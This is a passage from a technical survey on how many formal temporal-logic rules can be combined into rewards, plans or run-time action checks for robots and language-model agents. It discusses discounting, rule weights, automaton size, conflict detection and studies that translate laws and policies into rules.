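Each rule has its own Rabin automaton. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action, such as "vacuum" or "dock", and also chooses "keep" or "suspend" for each rule. If it keeps a rule, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the rule, the automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot pays the rule's weight. The total violation cost is

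the sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × (the weights of the rules suspended at step t)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Kasenberg and Scheutz use 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. Without discounting, a rule that the robot can never obey would have an infinite cost, and the robot couldn't compare options that both involve such a rule.

To plan, the software combines a model of the environment with all the automata. Each combined state records the situation in the rooms and the current state of every automaton. The software then takes these steps:

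1. It finds groups of combined states in which the robot can remain forever while meeting the automata's acceptance conditions.
2. For each state in such a group, it computes the lowest expected violation cost, using a standard method that updates the estimate for each state from the estimates for the states that can follow.
3. It extends the calculation to the other states, and makes the robot avoid actions that don't lead to any of the groups.

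The behaviour that violates the rules least within a group may skip a state that the robot has to visit infinitely often for an automaton to accept. The robot could avoid this by taking a random action from time to time. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz limited the robot to the actions that violate the rules least and searched for groups again, which solved the problem in every environment they tried.

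The software makes this plan once, before the robot starts. At each later step, the robot uses what has happened since to reconsider which rules it should count as suspended in the past. It can therefore recover from bad luck, such as a person making a mess just after the robot has finished cleaning.

### Four scenarios

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a simulation with two rooms and one person. In the first three scenarios, the person has a 12.5% chance per step of changing rooms and a 20% chance of making a harmless mess.

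The first scenario has only the cleaning rule, which the robot can't always obey, because messes keep appearing and its battery runs down. If it never recharged, it would eventually have to suspend the rule forever. It therefore cleans for as long as it can and then accepts some dirt while it recharges.

In the second case, a puddle would damage the robot if vacuumed but evaporates within three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning rule for those three steps, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming the puddle would incur a penalty of 200 for the damage. The robot therefore waits, and if a mess appears in the other room in the meantime, it cleans that.

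In the third case, broken glass on the floor damages the robot if it vacuums and injures the person if they enter the room. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, while vacuuming it up carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

The fourth scenario adds the rule about talking. The robot can now warn the person, who can then enter the room safely, but the person may be on the phone. It takes one step to reach them, and they will still be talking with a probability of 80%. The robot would then leave the glass on the floor forever, which means suspending the cleaning rule at every step. The cost is

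5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

| Scenario | Cost of each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| puddle | wait 2.97, vacuum 200 | wait |
| glass, no warning possible | leave it at least 5,001, vacuum 200 | vacuum |
| glass, warning possible | warn and leave it 103.96, vacuum 200 | warn |

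These choices look sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, warning the person would cost

5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98

Vacuuming would still carry a penalty of 200, so the robot would now vacuum up the glass and damage itself. (This is the writer's arithmetic, not a result from the paper.) The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949, even though people's priorities among phone calls, clean floors and undamaged robots stay the same. At 0.99, a floor that stays dirty forever counts as much as 100 dirty steps now, and at 0.995 it counts as much as 200.

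Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less. This discounting is more troubling for injuries. By the same formula, an injury to a person 530 steps from now would carry a penalty of 40,000 × 0.99⁵³⁰, or about 194. A robot that had to choose between that injury and damage to itself today would choose the injury.

They also mention the alternative of minimising the average cost per step over an infinite run. This would also reverse the fourth decision, because a permanently dirty floor costs 1 per step on average, while a one-time cost of 200 averages to zero. But they point out that, for the same reason, temporary violations would not count. The robot could injure somebody once and still have an average cost of zero.

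The way a formula is written can also change the penalty. Suppose the office gives "grant every request at once" a weight of 1 and uses a discount factor of 0.99. If the formula is G(request → granted), an agent that receives one request and never grants it suspends the rule for one step and incurs a penalty of 1. If the formula is G ¬open_request, where "open_request" is true from the moment the agent fails to grant a request until it grants it, the agent has to suspend the rule at every step and incurs a penalty of 100. The same behaviours satisfy both formulas, so a test for logical equivalence that included the definition of "open_request" would not distinguish them. If a language model translates some rules one way and some the other, the penalties for rules with the same weight can differ by a factor of 100.

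### Weights in a growing rule set

Four rules are few enough to balance by hand, but in a larger set, minor rules can together outweigh an important one. Suppose the office promises 300 services, each under its own rule with a weight of 1, and people ask for all of them during an alarm. Refusing carries a penalty of 300, while granting everything breaks only the alarm rule and carries a penalty of 200. The agent therefore grants the requests. With only 50 services, it would have followed the alarm rule, so adding services can change which rule gives way even if the alarm rule's weight stays the same.

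This is sometimes the right result, since enough minor harms can outweigh a serious one. But counting rules is a poor way to measure harm, because splitting or repeating a rule increases its influence, as it does in the search for a largest consistent subset.

To prevent minor rules from adding up, the weight of each rule must exceed the total of all the weights below it. Veer and colleagues use this to turn a strict order into a single reward:

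R = the sum over all rules i of (aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × sᵢ + ρᵢ/N), with a > 2

Here ρᵢ measures how clearly the trajectory satisfies or violates rule i, scaled to lie between −a/2 and a/2. The first term reproduces the ranking, and the second decides between trajectories that satisfy the same rules. With a = 2.01, the value they use, the weights for three rules are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0. This method is faster than planning with a strict order, which can require solving up to 2ᴺ optimisation problems, one for each combination of rules, while their planner solves two. It first picks the best of 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines it, and it can update the car's plan about seven to ten times a second.

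But the weights grow quickly. With 100 rules, the highest would be about 2 × 10³⁰. Computers usually store such numbers with about 16 significant digits, so if a trajectory satisfies the top rule, the contributions of more than 40 of the lowest rules are lost to rounding. Grouping the rules into a dozen levels, as Censi and colleagues propose, would avoid this, but minor rules could then add up within a level. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a similar combination, ordering the levels and weighting the rules within each one, although their robot uses only weights.

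Their planning method has a more serious limit. They write that it takes exponential time and space in the number of norms and becomes intractable even for "moderately-sized sets of norms". For each ordinary action, the robot has 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" to consider with four rules, and would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ with 100. The combined automata grow too. They suggest looking for ways to predict which rules are relevant in a given situation, so the robot can leave out the rest. They tested the method on only the four scenarios, with formulas and weights they wrote themselves.

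### Where the priorities come from

A handbook may contain both office rules but no statement of which one takes priority. All three methods require this information, and a translator that sticks closely to the text can't supply it.

Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability are too important for engineers to choose and belong in national or global regulations, after an informed public debate. They would let manufacturers settle the rest or learn some of them from data. They fix only the safety of people at the top and leave the order of all other groups of rules open to discussion. Manas and colleagues nevertheless summarise the proposal as a fixed ranking, with ethics above traffic law and traffic law above local custom. If experts can turn an open question into a fixed ranking when summarising a paper, a language model may well do the same when translating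 a handbook.

A language model can also supply a priority on purpose. In one case from *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), there is a reason to give a treatment and a reason not to. The system's logic can represent both as conditional obligations, but it isn't designed to weigh them. The model rephrased its explanation so that it gave precedence to the reason for the treatment when a certain fact holds. In the logic, this became another conditional obligation, which implies that the treatment ought to be given.

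The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the precedence, so a wrong or invented priority would pass the same check. A model that had to rank the two office rules would probably put the alarm rule first for general safety reasons. But refusing a request to unlock an emergency exit during a fire alarm could be dangerous. Neither the proposition "request" nor a priority between the two formulas specifies what somebody is asking for.

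People can make these decisions if the software shows them what they would give up with each choice. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that lets people use a language model to explore conflicts among their goals, including goals written in LTLf. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and the cooking both fall in the evening. The parent can choose which of these three familiar goals to give up without having to assign numerical weights to them.

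Ranking a whole handbook this way would take far more effort. Putting 100 rules in a strict order can require at least 525 pairwise comparisons, however the software chooses the pairs. Most of those comparisons would be unnecessary if handbooks resemble the SLEEC rule sets, in which few pairs of rules conflict. A developer could search for the conflicts first and ask people only about those, showing them the history that leads to each one. For the alarm rule, the reviewer would then see a request to unlock an exit and a request for stationery as separate cases.

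A rulebook or a superiority relation can store these answers without a complete ranking, but someone has to check that they are consistent. Suppose one reviewer puts safety above privacy, another puts privacy above punctuality, and a third puts punctuality above safety. Priorities in a rulebook are transitive, so this cycle gives all three rules the same rank. The software would accept the result, and none of the three decisions would have any effect. Searching for cycles takes very little time, even with hundreds of rules, and the reviewers can then resolve any conflicting priorities together.

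## Building one reward from many rules

After the office has decided which rule gives way, the developer must turn the whole set into a reward. The developer can either compile the conjunction of all the rules into a single automaton and reward the agent when that automaton accepts, or build an automaton for each rule and add up the resulting rewards.

For the conjunction, each state of the combined automaton is a list of states, one from each rule's automaton. The rules' automata read each step together, and the combined automaton accepts only if all of them do. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines such a combination for two reward machines. It gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches a state that both machines accept and 0 otherwise.

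For the sum, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, attach a reward rᵢ to each LTLf rule. At every step, the agent receives

R = the sum of rᵢ over all rules i whose automaton is in an accepting state

on top of whatever it already earns for its task. The idea is older. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) also treats such rewards as "independent and additive", so two formulas worth 5.2 and 7.3 pay 12.5 when both conditions hold. The rᵢ are weights, and they raise the same problems as the weights in a ranking.

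### How a conflict goes unnoticed

The three request rules from the consistency test require that every request is granted, that nobody grants anything, and that somebody makes a request. The combined automaton has no path to an accepting state, so the agent never receives the reward. Every policy therefore has an expected reward of 0, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

A consistent set of rules can also produce a training log full of zeros. If an untrained agent satisfies each rule half the time by chance, independently of the others, it earns its first reward after about a thousand episodes on average with ten rules, but after about a billion with thirty. So the log doesn't show whether the rules contradict each other or are just hard to satisfy together. A solver can check for a contradiction before training starts. Minimising the combined automaton also reveals one, because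 the automaton for an unsatisfiable set shrinks to a single rejecting state.

Penalties can make the outcome worse. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward of 1 when all the automata accept, −1 as soon as one of them can never accept again, and 0 if time runs out. If a developer used this reward for the three request rules, with a separate automaton for each, the agent could receive −1 only by breaking the ban on grants. It would learn never to grant anything, so the ban would take priority over the other rules even though nobody had ranked it first.

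Adding the rewards hides the conflict in another way. Suppose the agent receives 1 at the end of each episode for every rule it has satisfied, and a user always makes a request. Granting the request satisfies the first and third rules, and refusing it satisfies the second and third. The agent earns 2 either way, so if granting carries a penalty of 0.1 for effort, it refuses, and the penalty has decided which rule it breaks. In a set of 100 rules with one such conflict, the agent could score 99, which looks like successful training with one rule left to learn.

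Adding up a separate reward for each rule can also favour a policy that always breaks a rule, even when the rules don't conflict. Suppose one policy satisfies all three rules of a consistent set with 60% probability and otherwise breaks all three, while another always satisfies exactly two. With one point per satisfied rule, the first policy averages 1.8 points and the second 2. A reward of one point for satisfying the conjunction favours the first policy, which averages 0.6 points to the second's 0.

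If the developer has a model of the environment, planning software can search for the best compromise directly. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives each rule a reward and looks for the path with the highest total. Trying every subset of n rules could take 2ⁿ runs of a model checker, so the method builds one automaton for the conjunction of the rules and records the rewards as weights on it. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses planning in reinforcement learning: it first plans a sequence of places to reach and avoid, then rewards the agent for each stage. In both cases, a person can compare the plan with the rules to see what it violates, which the agent's total reward doesn't show.

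### How many states the combined automaton needs

A prohibition G ¬p needs two states, "unbroken" and "broken", and no transition leads out of "broken". Two prohibitions give four pairs of states, and in three of them at least one rule is broken. The conjunction can't hold once a rule is broken, so these three can merge into one failure state. Any number of prohibitions still needs only two states, because together they are equivalent to G ¬(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ … ∨ pₙ). Adding a prohibition to other rules adds at most one failure state.

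A response rule G(p → F q) also needs two states, "clear" and "waiting", but the agent can always leave "waiting" by delivering the response. With n such rules over different propositions, the automaton has to track which responses are pending. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and all of them can occur because a single step can trigger any subset of the rules.

No two of these combinations can share a state. Suppose responses 1 and 2 are pending in one state and only response 1 is pending in another. If the agent delivers response 1 and the trace ends, the automaton must accept from the second state but not from the first. A similar continuation separates any two combinations, so the smallest automaton has exactly 2ⁿ states. That is 1,024 states for ten rules, about 1.07 billion for thirty and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

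Deadlines make the automaton larger still. If the agent has k steps to respond, the automaton must also track how much time is left, which takes k + 1 states per rule plus a shared failure state. With one-minute steps, a ten-minute deadline of the kind common in SLEEC rules needs 11 states in addition to the failure state.

| Type of rule | States for 10 rules | States for 30 rules |
|---|---|---|
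| prohibitions | 2 | 2 |
| responses without deadlines, all different | 1,024 | about 1.1 billion |
| different triggers, one shared response | 2 | 2 |
| responses within 10 steps, all different | about 26 billion | about 1.7 × 10³¹ |

The automaton in the third row is small because it only has to track whether the shared response is still due, not which rule triggered it. Rules in real sets often overlap like this. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives ten rules for a robot that delivers a book. Five are response rules, but three of them require the same visit to the television, so there are only three different responses to track and 8 combinations instead of 32. Two rules about the order of actions need two states each, and "you can visit hallway at most three times" needs seven. The two prohibitions share the failure state, so the whole set needs at most 8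 × 2 × 2 × 7 + 1 = 225 states.

Rules about order can even reduce the number of states. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a task in which an agent must visit six objects, two each of red, blue and green. Without further rules, the automaton needs a state for each of the 2⁶ = 64 subsets of objects the agent may have visited. But the agent must also finish the red objects before the blue ones and the blue before the green, which leaves only ten possible subsets. Any other order leads to a failure state.

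These counts assume finite traces. For infinite traces, the choice of translation software can matter more than the rules. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) compares translations of conditions such as "if a keeps recurring, b keeps recurring too". For three such conditions joined by "and", an established tool built an automaton with 1,304,706 states. The paper's method built one with 65 states, but with a more complicated acceptance condition. Converting it to an ordinary Rabin automaton produces up to 1,560 states.

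A single long formula can require a larger automaton than many short ones. *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) gives an upper bound on the number of states that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For finite traces, if each rule needs at most m states, a combined automaton for n rules needs at most mⁿ, which is singly exponential in the number of rules. That is still far too many for an agent that stores a separate value for each pair of environment state and automaton state. In an environment with 100 locations, the agent would have about 100,000 pairs to learn with ten different two-state response rules, and about 107 billion with thirty.

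### Keeping the automata separate

De Giacomo and colleagues run one small automaton for each rule instead of building the combined automaton. Each automaton updates independently at every step, and the agent receives their current states along with its observations. For thirty response rules, the software stores 60 states instead of a billion, and the agent receives thirty extra yes-or-no values.

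One of their examples is a robot that serves a party. The restraining bolt requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot's sensors needn't record anyone's age or what they have already received, because the bolt tracks both and passes the states of its automata to the robot. The example also shows how one English sentence can become many rules. Each guest may have received nothing, a drink, a snack or both, so twenty guests give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, which twenty small automata can track easily.

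A developer who keeps the automata separate doesn't have to add their rewards together. Yalcinkaya and colleagues keep theirs separate but give a reward only when all of them accept.

This method saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of situations the agent may face. An agent that has learned what to do when responses 3 and 7 are pending may never have seen 3, 7 and 12 pending together, and would then have to generalise. The method also makes conflicts harder to detect. If a set of rules is unsatisfiable, the combined automaton has no route to acceptance, but each separate automaton can still have one. The developer therefore also has to run a solver on the whole set.

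### Splitting the set and activating fewer rules

If some rules share no propositions with the rest, the developer can treat them as a separate group. Thirty response rules in ten groups of three need ten automata with eight states each. A solver can also check each group separately, and if every group is satisfiable, so is the whole set. (On finite traces, the groups must also be satisfiable by traces of the same length.)

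This division can miss physical constraints that the rules don't state. A rule about the kitchen and a rule about the hallway may share no proposition, yet a robot can't be in both places at once. The developer can add that fact as an axiom, but the axiom then links the two groups. Even one widely used proposition, such as "alarm" or "user present", could join most of a handbook into one group.

Another option is to activate a rule only when it becomes relevant, as Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest for larger sets of norms. If at most three of thirty responses are ever pending at once, only 4,526 of the billion combinations can occur. The software has to keep an activated rule active until the agent responds, or the agent could escape a duty by leaving the room where it arose.

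An agent that sees only the active rules cannot plan for rules that become active later. In the earlier example with events A, B and C and a 7-hour ban on C, carrying out B too soon after A makes a violation inevitable. If the rule that C must follow B becomes active only when B happens, the agent has no reason to delay B.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues show the same weakness in a small grid, where an agent must visit an orange square and then a green one. A method that plans only for the next goal goes to the nearest orange square, even if the other orange square is closer to the green one. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which also pursues one goal at a time, acknowledges that looking ahead may save steps. In a rule set, failing to look ahead can have worse consequences than a longer route.

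### Blocking actions instead of rewarding them

Yang and colleagues don't put the rules into a reward at all. Their "safety chip" checks each action that a language model proposes for a robot:

1. GPT-4 translates each English rule into LTL, and experts check the formulas.
2. Software joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into one automaton.
3. Before each action, the software predicts which propositions the action will change and moves the automaton forward.
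4. If the new state has no path to acceptance, the software blocks the action. A language model explains which rule the action would break, and the robot's model proposes another.
5. The robot may stop only if the automaton is in an accepting state.

They first tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules per task. These are the averages, where "safe" means that the robot broke no rule:

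| Method | Rooms: task done | Rooms: safe | Objects: task done | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| safety chip, formulas checked | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The second row shows the effect of translation errors when a system enforces the rules strictly. In the tasks about rooms, the robot's completion rate was 22 percentage points lower with unchecked formulas, and it still broke a rule in 16% of runs.

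Yang and colleagues gave a Spot robot two tasks with up to ten rules each. With the checked formulas, the robot broke no rules and completed 98% of the runs. When the rules were only in the prompt, it was never safe with more than five rules. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The safety chip stopped the robot, which broke no rules, and a blocked task is a much clearer sign of a conflict than a reward of 99 out of 100.

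Run-time checking works only if the software correctly predicts what each action will change, which Yang and colleagues assume. A path to an accepting state in the automaton may also depend on events that the robot can't cause. If a request arrives during an alarm and the rules require the robot both to grant it immediately and not to grant it, blocking every action still breaks a rule, because doing nothing refuses the request. The method also still needs the combined automaton, which can be large. Checking each rule separately would avoid building it, but would miss cases in which each rule can still be satisfied on its own and the whole set can't.

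### Learning experiments with several rules

Researchers have trained agents on sets of rules far smaller than a handbook. The table includes the Spot robot for comparison, although the robot plans its actions and doesn't learn from a reward. The table also includes *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), in which language models wrote reward machines and the code that detects their propositions.

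| Experiment | Environment | In force at once | Written by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yalcinkaya and colleagues | dummy environment where the agent only picks symbols | up to 10 automata | random generator | nearly 100% satisfied |
| Yalcinkaya and colleagues | Letterworld, a 7 × 7 grid | up to 5 automata | random generator | over 95% satisfied |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world | 1 machine; 10 tasks in training | language models | success stays high with 10 tasks |
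| Parac and Ardon | a grid, a robot arm and a 3D world | 1 machine per task; 12 tasks | experts | 53–100% success |
| Yang and colleagues (no learning) | Spot robot | up to 10 rules | GPT-4, checked by experts | 100% safe, 98% success |

The largest set in these learning experiments is ten automata, in an environment with no obstacles or distances, though there may be larger sets elsewhere in the literature. A neural network takes the automata as input in the form of a graph, joined by an "AND" node, and summarises them in 32 numbers for the agent. Ten automata with ten states each would have up to 10 billion combined states, but the network only has to process about a hundred individual states.

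Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained this network in the dummy environment on sets of at most five automata, so its success with ten shows that it can generalise to larger sets. Letterworld agents that started without this training barely learned their tasks, which illustrates how little an agent can learn from a reward for satisfying everything at once.

The test with ten automata was easier than following ten rules from a handbook. The software drew the number of automata at random between one and ten, and each automaton required only one symbol while forbidding others. Few of the sets can have been contradictory, because the agent satisfied nearly all of them, although two such tasks can conflict, for example "reach A before B" and "reach B before A". An episode also ends as soon as every automaton accepts, so a rule such as G ¬p would count as achieved at the start, whereas a handbook's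 prohibitions have to hold for as long as the agent operates.

The experiments with machines written by language models involve more tasks, but only one machine at a time. In MiniGrid, another grid world, GPT-4o wrote the machines, and the agent that used them was the only one to solve three tasks that involve finding keys, opening doors and moving obstacles. In a world modelled on Minecraft, such a machine rewarded each stage of a longer task, which helped an agent learn to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write 1,000 machines and used another language model to grade them. Larger models wrote correct machines more often, but nobody combined the 1,000 machines into one reward.

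Parac and Ardon come closer to building a reward from parts. Their language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, first lists propositions for all the tasks in an environment, so that the tasks share a vocabulary. It then splits each task into independent subtasks, writes a machine for each, and combines the machines. In 114 of 120 runs, the combined machine was equivalent to one written by experts, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the experts' propositions, all 120 were correct. However, Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the experts' machines, not the generated ones. None of the learning experiments in the table trained an agent on a conjunction of separate rules translated by a language model.

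Their work also points to a problem that grows with the number of propositions. Gemma 4 also labels which propositions are true in the images, and some of its labels are wrong. When the robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and lock both, agents succeeded in 53% of episodes with Gemma 4's labels and in 97% with correct ones. A large set of prohibitions is especially vulnerable because a single false violation moves the automaton into its failure state. Suppose there are 100 prohibitions, each about a different proposition, and the model mislabels each proposition in 0.1% of steps. An agent that breaks no rule would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 100 steps without a false violation.

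Parac and Ardon reduce this problem by tracking a probability for every machine state instead of a single current state. When they flipped 2% of the labels in the grid world, the success rate on the six-object task was 79% with this method and 55% without it. But the calculation uses a table with an entry for each combination of a pair of machine states and a possible set of labels. Ten different response rules give 1,024 states and 20 propositions, so the table would have about 1.1 trillion entries.

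## Tests on real laws, policies and manuals

Laws and office manuals are not usually written for a solver. Sentences refer to other sentences, definitions appear in other chapters, and many important words are undefined. To find conflicts in such a text, a developer can have a language model either translate it into formal rules for a solver to compare, or read the passages and report directly which ones contradict each other.

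Hsia and colleagues applied the first approach to financial statutes, and Hall and Eiers applied it to the requirements for a dialysis machine. Both studies used a solver to check whole sets of rules. Other studies have worked with longer or messier documents, but they report much less about whether the extracted rules are consistent with each other.

### Rules extracted from policies and traffic law

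*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from four documents: part of the EU AI Act, a risk-management framework from the US standards institute NIST, the HIPAA Privacy Rule for American health data, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. A language model reads the text paragraph by paragraph and fills in a record for each rule, with fields for who must comply, what they must do, and the context, conditions and exceptions. Further model calls review the records and repair faulty ones, and software merges duplicates.

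| Document | Rules extracted | Left after merging | Cost | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 63 | 51 | $3.50 | 4–7 hours |
| NIST framework | 122 | 117 | $6.00 | 10–16 hours |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 94 | 77 | $4.00 | 6–10 hours |
| Microsoft standard | 196 | 140 | $6.50 | 12–19 hours |

The merged sets add up to 385 rules, but the paper gives a total of 427. The difference matches an unnamed fifth set of 42 rules that appears in one list.

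In an optional step, software encodes the rules as logical constraints, and a solver searches for rules with overlapping scopes that require and forbid the same thing. Datla and colleagues don't report how many contradictions this step found or whether people confirmed any. They measured how much the reviewing, repairing and merging steps contribute, but not how much the solver does. So we don't know whether the 51 rules from the AI Act, or any of the other sets, are consistent.

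The solver would also have trouble detecting when two rules concern "the same thing", because each record stores its requirement as an English sentence and the paper doesn't explain how differently worded sentences become one proposition. The format also has no temporal operators, so it couldn't express a chain of deadlines like the one with events A, B and C. Datla and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture constraints on time.

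The extraction is less accurate than the paper's summary suggests. Depending on the document, the system produced a rule for 55% to 76% of the passages in which people had found one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the content of its fields had an average similarity to the human version of 0.24 to 0.30. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with review and repair scored higher, at 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions. Those two fields matter most for solving because they determine what a rule requires and when it applies.

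Merging can also lose rules. One rule from the AI Act requires providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias. Another requires their records to state why they needed sensitive data and why alternatives would not work. The software, which merges rules with similar meanings, merged these two, and Datla and colleagues regard them as a single obligation. But a provider that wrote down a reason without verifying anything would satisfy only the second rule. The solver-based redundancy test described earlier would keep both if the formulas distinguished verifying from recording.

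Datla and colleagues also enforced three of the extracted HIPAA rules on an AI assistant, and its violation rate over 60 prompts fell from 34% to 5%. The test doesn't show how an agent would perform under all 77 rules.

Traffic law suits temporal logic better, because many of its rules are about what a driver must do before, during or after something else. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, collected 50 rules, mainly from Germany's road traffic regulations and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They used language models to translate the rules into metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to operators such as G and F. For example, "signal for t seconds before overtaking" becomes a rule that whenever the car overtakes, its turn signal must have been on for the preceding t seconds.

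GPT-4 translated 72.9% of the rules correctly when the prompt contained two worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8% when the examples gave only the formulas. These percentages correspond to 35 and 21 out of 48 rules, presumably because two of the 50 served as examples. The most common mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. Newer models would probably do better.

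Manas and colleagues compared each formula with a reference and then used formulas to monitor simulated drives. They did not test whether all 50 rules can be satisfied at once, although a solver could have checked this for both the translations and the reference formulas. Because 13 of the translations were wrong, a conflict among them might have come from the model's errors rather than from the law.

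The system *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) goes further than either of these in verifying individual rules. It uses Claude Opus 4.7 to turn each rule of a policy into a small program that checks an agent's steps while the agent works. For example, a shop's policy allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original payment method. Before the agent issues a refund, the program compares the refund's destination with the original payment method and blocks the refund if they differ. In one version, the model writes a specification of the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, along with the checking programs and a proof that each program matches its rule. A person then has to check only the specification, not the code, against the policy.

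These checks help agents considerably. On 114 customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 32.2% without checks and 42.1% with checks from the written policy. Adding rules that the researchers derived from failed attempts raised the score to 71.1%, and adding checks derived from each user's request raised it to 87.7%. With Lean versions of the checks, the score was 83.8%. Part of the gap between 42.1% and 71.1% arose because the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Even a perfect formalisation of the policy would have accepted less than 2 GB.

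The proofs cover one rule at a time. Suppose the shop also requires refunds to go to a gift card if the customer's bank card has expired. When a customer cancels an order paid for with a card that has since expired, one program allows a refund only to that card, and the other only to a gift card. Lean would accept both proofs, because each program matches its rule. The agent would get up to five corrections and then stop with "No solution", leaving the customer without a refund. Bhat and colleagues rely on a human reviewer to check that the specification contains no unsatisfiable or conflicting rules, and their main results include no test of this.

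| Study | Rules | Formal language | Did a solver check the set? | Conflicts found | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datla and colleagues | 385 from four documents | records turned into solver constraints | optional step for rules that require and forbid the same thing | not reported | not reported |
| Manas and colleagues | 50 from traffic law | MTL | no | not tested | not tested |
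| Bhat and colleagues | not given in the main text | Python, Lean and constraints for the solver z3 | no, left to a reviewer | not reported | not reported |

By contrast, N-Check and the Bosch studies found dozens of conflicts once people had formalised the rules. The empty cells above don't mean that laws and policies contain fewer conflicts, since the researchers who studied them mostly wanted to know whether a model can translate a rule or whether an agent obeys it.

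### Asking a model to find the contradictions

The most detailed evidence on direct reading comes from police policies. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that a US police department is piloting on about 84 policy documents. The system labels a pair of passages as conflicting, redundant, similar or different. The documents contain nearly 20,000 passages, which form about 195 million pairs, so the system needs a way to avoid judging every pair.

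Its cheaper mode finds the passages closest in content to each passage and has a language model judge only those pairs. A scan of the whole library took five minutes and cost $13, but the model judged only 4,807 pairs. Rules can conflict without resembling each other. For example, one passage bans narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty and another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither is among the other's 20 closest matches.

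The more thorough mode compares a chosen document with others section by section. A small model rewrites the document as a list of one-sentence requirements, then compares this list with each section of the other documents and flags pairs that might be related. A larger model judges each flagged pair. Comparing one procedure with two others took 150 seconds and cost $1.60. Baker and colleagues estimate that comparing one procedure with the whole library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. At that rate, comparing each of the 78 documents in the index with the whole library would cost $3,100 to $6,200.

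Baker and colleagues tested both modes on 302 pairs of real passages, including 26 conflicts. When the thorough mode received the right section and a short list of requirements that included the right one, it recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts. It also labelled 34 other pairs as conflicts, so its precision was only 40%. When it had to find the passages itself, it recognised 16 conflicts. The small model discarded six of the other ten, and the larger model mislabelled four. They estimate that the system finds and recognises 42% to 46% of conflicts in the cheaper mode, depending on which model judges the pairs.

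Precision would be much lower in daily use, because conflicts are rarer in a real library than in the test. If they were a tenth as common, about two of the 36 flagged pairs would be real conflicts, giving a precision of 6%. That may still be acceptable, since a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but will never see a conflict that the system misses.

The numbers are also less certain than they look. Language models labeled the test data, and people checked only the disputed labels. Baker and colleagues improved the system using the same 302 pairs, so its recall on new documents may be lower. The department's reviewers commented on the output, but the paper doesn't report how many conflicts they confirmed.

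A stronger model doesn't necessarily help. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the larger model, recall for conflicts on pairs given to the system dropped from 88% to 42%. But Baker and colleagues had tuned the prompts for Sonnet, so the drop may be due more to the prompts than to the models.

Most sentences in privacy policies describe what a company does instead of what somebody must do, but they can still contradict each other. For example, a policy might state that the company collects no personal information and later that it collects email addresses. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared two older tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps, about 53,000 words in total.

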